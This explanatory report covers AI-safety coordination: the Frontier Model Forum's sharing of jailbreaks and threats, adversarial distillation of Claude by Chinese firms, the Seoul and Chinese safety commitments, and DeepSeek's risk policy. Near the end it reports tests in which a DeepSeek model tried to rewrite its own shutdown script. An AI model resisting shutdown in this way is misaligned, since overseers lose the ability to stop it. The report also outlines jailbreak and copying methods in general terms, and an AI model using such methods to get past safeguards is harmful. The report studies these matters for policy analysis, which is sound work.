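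In 2025, the United States and China were nevertheless both still participating members of the international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Two international standards organisations based in Geneva set up the committee, which first met in Beijing in 2018. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat, and China is represented by its national standards body. The committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when it began work, and remained chair after Huawei's listing.

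The committee's structure makes this easier. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and companies take part through their country's delegation, so the US government can put a Chinese company on a trade restriction list without removing China from the committee. The committee also works towards published documents, and the Commerce Department's exception protects that kind of activity.

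The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. A company in China or the United States can follow it and have an outside auditor certify that it does. But the standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must hold back a model.

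## The Frontier Model Forum and information-sharing among American developers

The Frontier Model Forum has only American companies as members and works directly on dangerous capabilities, unlike the international committee for AI standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, days after President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to *Publications*, the Forum's dated list of its output.

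The membership has not grown since. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six companies when testifying to a House of Representatives subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). xAI and Nvidia, which later signed the White House accord, were not among them.

### Who runs the Forum and pays for it

The Forum has the tax status of a business association, whereas the Partnership on AI is a charity. Member companies fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Split equally among six companies, the 2025 revenue would be $500,000 each, which is very little for companies of this size.

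Each member has one seat on the board. Most of the directors listed in the annual report work on policy or external affairs. OpenAI, for example, sent its head of national security policy, and Anthropic its head of global affairs.

No outsider has a seat at the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, its founders had planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and a 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised one. The September 2026 version no longer mentions the board, and the annual report lists no advisers. Campaigners and academics can influence the Forum only if its staff or members invite them to.

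The Forum has a policy against lobbying. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on the subject, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously while using its expertise. The Forum has since sent five public comments, all to American government bodies. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures, but he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. The Forum runs one of those channels, so its members had an interest in that advice.

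### Do the admission rules exclude Chinese developers?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three requirements, none of which mentions nationality.

| Requirement | What an applicant has to show | Likely obstacle for a leading Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | None |
| Safety record | Public acknowledgement of the risks, published guidelines for reducing them, reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and support for outside research | Convincing American competitors that its evidence is good enough |
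| Contribution | Taking part in the Forum's activities and funding its safety work for at least three years | Political pressure and, for some companies, export rules |

For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company ten months behind the leader would normally pass the capability test. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned against assuming that Chinese models still trailed by even six months in areas such as cybersecurity.

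The safety test leaves more room for judgement. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could cite the commitments it signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Publishing model weights would not disqualify the company, since Meta, a member, has done the same. But the Forum has not published a minimum score for applicants, and its existing members control the board.

The three-year funding requirement is longer than Baidu's membership in the Partnership on AI. Zhipu is also on the Entity List, so American members would probably need a licence to send it an unpublished method of attack. The written rules allow Chinese developers to join, but law, politics and the other members' discretion make admission very hard. Their absence is only weak evidence of a deliberate ban, because the Forum has not admitted another American company since 2024 either.

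### Research grants and technical reports

The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. According to the Forum's annual report, the donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The $12 million fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

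The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Researchers who want to test the members' models may now depend on the members' own association for money, which could discourage them from reporting unfavorable findings. The philanthropists' contributions reduce this problem only if the philanthropists help choose the projects.

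The grants have produced tests that developers can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used one to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The test has 322 questions, some with photographs and microscope images, and SecureBio has made it available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats but is reviewing whether releasing them would be dangerous.

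The Forum had also published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports by the end of July 2026. The reports explain how to carry out a safety framework, including testing for dangerous capabilities, choosing thresholds, adding safeguards and using outside assessors. A Chinese developer can read all of these publications without joining. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. This consensus is closer to a shared limit than anything in the Partnership on AI's checklist, though each company still decides whether its own model has reached that limit.

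### What members share under the 2025 agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information too sensitive to publish. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A "jailbreak", which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards |
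| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | The internet addresses an attacker uses |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with making a biological weapon |

Suppose Microsoft's researchers find a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to attack a water company. They check that it belongs in one of the categories, then send it to the other members through the Forum's confidential system. Security staff at Google try it on their own models. If it works, they can add it to their tests, train the model to resist it and watch for customers who use it.

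Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive from one another only for certain purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, evaluating models and conducting safety research. Most of the descriptions explicitly limit the use to safety or security. For example, Google could use a jailbreak reported by Microsoft to repair its own model, but not to persuade Microsoft's customers to switch.

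The six members have begun by sharing information only among themselves, although the Forum's mandate also covers governments, academics and civil society. Participation is voluntary, and the Forum's descriptions of the agreement include no deadline for sharing a discovery or penalty for withholding it.

Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks and when OpenAI was publishing its reports on malicious users. The agreement extends this sharing to material that nobody intends to publish.

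The May 2026 brief distinguishes information-sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. It warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, because engineers need to be able to discuss a near miss before they understand it. Keeping the two separate also suits the members, who would prefer to tell each other about a problem before telling a regulator.

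### How competition law limits the exchange

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or hold back products. Even without such an agreement, sharing commercial plans can be illegal if it weakens competition. Companies can usually defend an exchange about a security flaw, because fixing the flaw helps customers and the exchange reveals little about prices or sales.

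Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share. If OpenAI warns the other members that its unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, it also reveals how far its research has advanced. If it adds that the release will be delayed by two months, competitors learn that they have less need to hurry. The Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections, and they kept the agreement narrow.

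To slow down together, companies would need to exchange the information that competition law makes most awkward to share. In Gan's model, this kind of restraint reduced danger far more than safety spending did. The Forum's agreement helps members repair their models but does not cover a joint decision to build them more slowly.

The members still seem unsure where the legal limits are. In June 2026 Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under competition and export law. Export rules can affect sharing even among six American companies if they employ foreign engineers.

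### The first year's results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to prepare test data and advice on "dual-use" prompts, which either a scientist or an attacker might write. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers.

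The update includes no figures. In May the Forum added that the exchange had brought "concrete safety and security improvements", again without an example that outsiders could check. The Forum could publish how many flaws members shared, how many affected more than one company's models and how quickly the recipients fixed them, without revealing the flaws themselves. For now, the agreement is good evidence that competitors will talk about attacks on their products, but only the members know how much safer those products have become.

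### What distillation is

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to make a model reason or write software well.

Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April 2026 that people in the field largely regard distilling another company's model as legitimate too, unless the aim is to build a commercial competitor (Toner 2026).

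The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* uses the term for copying a model covertly or indirectly, often in breach of the model's terms of use. Copiers particularly want the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Developers usually hide most of it, so a copier may ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning, correct someone else's or explain in detail how it would grade an answer. Ordinary users make the same requests, so copying is hard to detect.

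### Anthropic's accusation

The Forum published that brief on 23 February 2026. On the same day, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---:|---|
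| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1 per cent. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

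Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, citing national security. It says the companies bought access through resellers that control large networks of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes the exact totals less certain, because some of the traffic could have come from ordinary users who could not buy Claude from Anthropic. Anthropic argues that it could identify the copiers by the volume and repetitiveness of their requests. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

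Anthropic had the best access to the evidence, but also a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its post describes the account records without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The details about individual employees and product schedules still make a fairly convincing case that these companies used Claude on a large scale. There is much less public evidence on how far their models improved as a result, because outsiders cannot tell from a count of exchanges which answers the companies trained on or what they could have done without those answers.

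### From a company's complaint to government policy

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information on attempts at copying. Two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the information-sharing "a strong first step" in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*.

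Fraudulent accounts fall under the agreement's second category because they are a form of unauthorised access. If Anthropic blocks a reseller, it can share technical details that help Google recognise the same reseller. Competition law probably allows this more readily than a joint decision about whom to serve, because each company still decides for itself which accounts to close.

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government promised to share what it knew with American AI companies and help them coordinate, PC Gamer reported. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

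On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and dated the copying back to late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

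*US agencies accuse six Chinese AI firms* (Blackwood, 2026) summarises the copying methods the agencies described, including fake accounts bought in bulk and prompts designed to extract hidden reasoning. The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, instead of closing their accounts. A company that follows this advice needs to be confident in its suspicions, because an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

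China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied the next day, telling Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Mao also called for more cooperation between the two countries. These remarks reject the charge in general terms but do not explain the particular accounts and prompts. By 18 September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to the headline of *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

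In November, after a seven-month investigation, the two House committees went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data. The committees had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, to learn why American businesses use Chinese models. For evidence of the copying, they cited federal investigations in their foreword and drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and conversations with frontier developers.

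The accusations that four parties made within nine months are not four independent confirmations. The advisory and Anthropic's February post use almost the same terms to describe a DeepSeek technique of asking a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies may have confirmed this with their own intelligence or relied on what Anthropic told them. The public evidence that Chinese developers copied on a large scale is stronger than the evidence that copying explains most of their success.

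### The case that this protects safeguards

Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A developer who wants to copy a model's programming ability might ask this "teacher" model a million ordinary programming questions. The teacher answers nearly all of them, so its responses include few refusals to write malicious software. A student model trained on those responses learns to program well but learns little about when to refuse.

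Meserole told Congress about two dangers of copying models. Foreign rivals could improve their own AI faster and use it against the United States, and if they released the copied models openly, criminals anywhere could use them without safeguards. On this view, preventing copying is as much the Forum's job as preventing jailbreaks, because both keep people from using a powerful model without its safeguards.

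Anthropic says only that copied models are "unlikely" to keep their safeguards. Neither its post nor the Forum's brief compares how often the accused companies' models and the American originals refuse dangerous requests. Such test results would strengthen the argument, since a copied model's developer could add its own safety training.

Open release also creates some of the danger, regardless of who made the model or how they trained it. The House committees point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that a hacker who broke into South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping distillation would not restore safeguards to models that people can download. It might delay the next, more capable open model, but the value of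 that delay depends on how much time distillation saves, and nobody has publicly established how much.

### The case that it makes safety one side's weapon

Critics can start from Toner's account of what people in the field consider legitimate. If distillation is acceptable until the student model competes with the teacher, the objection to it is commercial. A developer that copied a rival's model would break the terms of use even if it had excellent safeguards, while a harmless research project without safeguards might not trouble anyone.

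American officials have also been open about the commercial stakes. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". A Just Security article arguing for government action mentions damage to the economic basis of American leadership in AI, but puts more weight on keeping copied capabilities out of the Chinese military. These may be good reasons to act, but a Chinese developer will notice that its competitors use the same organisation to discuss biological weapons and to protect their market.

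This affects who can join, because a company can hardly enter an agreement whose other signatories use it to profile "threat actors" when it may be one itself. The six firms in the September advisory include most of the Chinese developers that a serious safety consortium would want. Those firms now have reason to see an invitation from the Forum as an attempt to gather evidence, and the Forum's members have reason to doubt that the firms would keep shared information confidential.

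Closing the channel to Chinese developers has disadvantages for Americans too. The House committees found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy. If a Forum member discovers a jailbreak that also works on one of those models, telling its Chinese developer would make American businesses safer. Members could repair their own systems first and then send a warning, as security researchers often do with flaws in ordinary software. The Forum's plan to share with non-members could include such warnings, but Zhipu's place on the Entity List would complicate this, and the political obstacles are greater than the legal ones.

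Both accounts are largely right. Copying at this scale can spread dangerous abilities, and the companies would want to stop it even if it didn't. The Forum could reduce the conflict by handling fraudulent accounts through a separate body with its own staff and records, as banks do when they share information on fraud. That would make it easier to include a Chinese company later in exchanges about jailbreaks and biological risks. It would also be somewhat less efficient for members, since the same security teams often deal with both problems.

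### Why members cannot certify one another

The information-sharing agreement covers attackers, flaws and dangerous abilities, but not a member that skips its own tests. As in the earlier two-developer example, even a patient developer can gain from a breach that stays hidden, and the Forum does little to expose one. It requires evidence of a company's safety reviews for admission, but it has published no procedure for checking later whether the reviews still take place.

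The members are badly placed to check one another. A company that let a competitor inspect its unreleased models would reveal its most valuable secrets. The inspector would gain from finding fault with a rival, or might overlook a fault in the hope that the rival would later do the same for it. All six would also suffer if a scandal at one of them led to stricter laws.

*Beyond Training* examines how this problem affects 20 methods of governing AI models in use, and rates how well each would work under four kinds of governance. Self-regulation comes out weakest, and is the only one of the four that makes any of the methods impossible. The three it rules out all produce technical proof of what a computer has run, for instance a certificate from secure hardware that a company used the model it had tested. Such a certificate is worth little unless someone independent vouches for it.

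One author made these ratings, assuming that self-regulation has no independent certifier. The paper acknowledges that accredited laboratories or outside auditors could change the result. It also finds that one method, keeping models' written reasoning open to inspection, suits voluntary cooperation particularly well. Companies do this in such different ways that a regulator would struggle to write a single rule, but the companies could agree on a common practice themselves. The Forum published a brief on the subject in January 2026.

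Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

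FINRA can inspect brokers, fine them and bar them from the industry. It can do so because the law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. If an authority for AI were voluntary and had no supervisor, a developer that disliked a finding could leave and keep selling its models. Such an authority could still employ independent inspectors, which would be an improvement on the Forum. But the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept their findings about Chinese companies if three American competitors had set up and funded the authority.

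## The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Rival companies can also make similar promises without setting up an organisation together. In May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a very similar document. The Carnegie Endowment researcher Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that most developers of powerful generative models have signed one or the other.

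### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Most of the large American developers signed, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris, Britain added two American companies, Nvidia and Magic AI, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, had complained in 2016 that the Partnership on AI was leaving out Chinese companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no later additions, so the list has 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

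The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The commitments center on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the developer reduces them. For example, a company might decide that it could not accept a model that guides a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It would then have to explain how it chose that limit, test how close each new model comes to it, and set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the limit, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

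Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit. They have to tell the public how they are carrying it out, except where the details would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share the withheld details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. They also have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing their models and checking whether they follow their framework.

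Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two developers can keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A developer a few months behind the leaders, as many Chinese companies have been, could argue that the commitments don't yet apply to its models. Because confidential details go to a company's home government, Zhipu would report to the Chinese government and Anthropic to the US government, and neither company would learn what the other had said.

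### Why most Chinese companies did not sign

Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies in the run-up to the summit, once they realised how much weaker the commitments would be without China, and cautions that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. The companies gave little or no public explanation, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

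Of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese document in December 2024, 14 never joined the Seoul list, although two others did so only weeks later. A late invitation may explain why the 14 missed the summit, but not why they didn't join afterwards, since they had by then accepted much of the same wording in the Chinese document.

Political approval is a more likely obstacle. Chinese companies have closer ties to their government than Western companies do to theirs, and Beijing often launches its own version of an international project before joining the original. In 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first of these summits. Signing a text announced by two American allies would be politically riskier for a Chinese executive than signing a domestic one.

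The thresholds may also have discouraged companies. Singer suggests that the Chinese document has no firm limits because Beijing could have seen them as too restrictive while it was trying to show that its earlier crackdown on technology companies was over. The same concern would discourage a company from accepting such limits abroad.

### How the two texts compare

The Chinese commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, and they are the only companies on both the Chinese and Seoul lists. Moonshot and StepFun, two other important developers,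 were not among the first signatories.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Assessment throughout a model's life, including before release | Risk management throughout development and deployment | Agree |
| Responsibility | Defined roles and enough resources | A named leader and specialised teams | Agree; China more specific |
| Testing | Internal and external tests for severe and new threats | Expert tests before each release or update, with a focus on reliability and uses such as medicine and finance | China firmer on timing, weaker on severe threats |
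| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Weaker in China |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the risk stays too high | Nothing | Seoul only |
| Safety framework | Published before the Paris summit | No framework or deadline | Seoul only |
| Public reporting | Abilities, limits, suitable uses and how the company keeps its promises | Abilities, limits, suitable uses, risks and safety measures | Mostly agree |
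| Outside scrutiny | An explanation of outsiders' role, if any | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" | Weaker in China |
| Reporting to government | Confidential details for the home government, as appropriate | Nothing | Seoul only |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Regular tests for break-ins, and an emergency plan | Agree on the aim; China more detailed |
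| Training and user data | Nothing specific | Protection against tampering, leaks and unauthorised access | China only |
| Open release | Nothing specific | "Appropriate" safety measures | China only |
| AI-generated media | Ways for users to recognise it | Nothing | Seoul only |
| Research | Work on risks to society and on major global problems | Work on new risks and on major social problems | Agree |

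The most important difference is in the row on stopping. A company could test a model carefully, find that it is dangerous and release it anyway with a warning, without breaking any of the Chinese commitments. Under the Seoul text, it would have to hold the model back if it had set its threshold sensibly.

The Chinese text is better on open release because it at least requires "appropriate" measures, though that requirement is vague. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu all publish model weights, but the document they signed at Seoul has no specific rule for models that their developers cannot recall.

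China revised its text in July 2025 under a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a post on a Chinese cybersecurity site, reproduces the new version in Chinese and English. A seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing and reducing risks. The sixth now includes preventing misuse of AI in high-risk settings but no longer mentions the "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents that companies had promised to study in the earlier version. The revision moved closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse but further from them on loss of control, and it still has no rule on when to stop.

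Chinese companies may nonetheless have more reason to take their weaker commitments seriously. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge issued by the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. If the ministry also bases regulations on the safety commitments, companies that prepared early will find it easier to comply. No single regulator could turn the Seoul commitments into law for all their signatories.

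### Who published a safety framework

By March 2025, shortly after the deadline, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic AI, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They included nine of the 11 American signatories and three of the six from countries other than the United States and China. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, apparently had not. Two of the Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed only days before the deadline, but the third, Zhipu, had had nearly nine months, as had IBM and Mistral, which also missed it.

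The commitments did not prompt all 12 frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs before they signed, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked companies to publish one "unless they have already done so". But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, so the deadline probably made a difference. xAI's was a draft, which the company did not finish until August.

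The frameworks have much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that developers commit to testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and adding safeguards as those abilities grow. They also set conditions for halting development and deployment. As written, these policies cover the core of what companies promised at Seoul.

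They are less complete on how companies choose their limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the campaign group's assessment of AI companies, found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead, it kept a list of worrying abilities, which it shared only with selected organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list private is defensible, since the Seoul text allows companies to withhold dangerous details, but the missing explanation is harder to defend because signatories promised one and could give it without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

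Other thresholds are public but imprecise. The institute describes a framework that has "High" and "Critical" levels, the terms OpenAI uses, and defines dangerous abilities in words instead of test scores. Such definitions can cover dangers that no existing test measures, but companies can also interpret them in their own favor. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify.

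*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also calls for governments to be able to enforce the thresholds, which goes well beyond what companies accepted at Seoul.

Google, one of the signatories, disclosed in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had become so much better at helping with cyberattacks that it passed an "early warning" level, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. The Seoul text calls for this monitoring. But people had been using the model for several weeks before Google published its model card, which describes the model's abilities and test results.

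There are also signs that companies will slow down. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Both decisions fit the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, though outsiders cannot verify the companies' reasons.

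### Nine models out of 857

The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

| What the company had published | Models | Share |
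|---|---:|---:|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, a result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some safety information, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety information | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures for the 13 models in the third row are the total minus the other groups. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Chinese commitments in 2024, with ByteDance signing through Volcano Engine. Two of those seven, Zhipu and MiniMax, had also signed at Seoul.

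The count covers only what companies published, and SemiAnalysis acknowledges that they could have tested models privately. DeepSeek apparently did. In September 2025 the technology newspaper DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The company released no details. Experts told the newspaper that Beijing's caution about AI risks encourages Chinese companies to be discreet, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money.

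The total also includes models released up to three years before either set of commitments existed, and it gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. Even if half of the 857 models came out before December 2024 and all 31 published results belonged to the later half, the share with a result would only double to about 7 per cent, and the share with one by launch would be about 2 per cent. A count limited to each company's most capable model each year could give a quite different share, and would be more informative about frontier safety.

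A missing test result also does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The Chinese commitments require companies to test models before release and provide information about their risks, but do not explicitly require them to publish test scores. The 813 models with no safety information are stronger evidence of breaches, because companies that signed in 2024 promised to tell the public about potential risks. Some of those models predate the promise, so the number of breaches must be smaller than 813.

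Signatories may have reported elsewhere. A reader commented on the website AI Frontiers that DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the Chinese commitments, and linked to a page run by the alliance's secretariat. A company-wide account like this could show that a safety team exists, but SemiAnalysis would count it only if it included a result for a particular model.

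There seems to be no equivalent count of American releases, so the 3.6 per cent cannot show how far China lags behind. A fair comparison would have to include every small or experimental model that Google, Meta and Microsoft have released since 2021. The American share would probably be low too, though higher for flagship models, for which leading American developers now routinely publish safety results. Gemini 2.5 Pro would count only if the comparison included results published after launch.

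### What DeepSeek's policy binds it to

On 3 December 2026, two years after signing the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well safeguards work, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技).

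The policy requires separate approval for online access and for downloadable weights. DeepSeek can filter what a model does on its own servers, but the downloadable weights don't include those filters. Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation that belongs to the Partnership on AI, recently tested a DeepSeek model with and without filters. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of trials with filters and 40 per cent without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). DeepSeek now promises to test every model without filters before releasing its weights.

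The further requirements depend on how the model compares with rivals in each of the four risk areas. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe three levels.

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Requirements for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards and approval from its ethics committee |
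| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a written internal analysis showing that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. The committee has at least seven members from departments including management, security, law and product development, and may invite outside experts. The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

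DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, but this policy is closer to the Seoul text than to the Chinese one because it includes red lines and conditions for withholding a model. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, notes that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. The company can change it, and its own employees decide whether a model passes. The policy sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis for an L3 model. It does promise that each new model card will state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish the model, and this is the easiest promise for outsiders to check.

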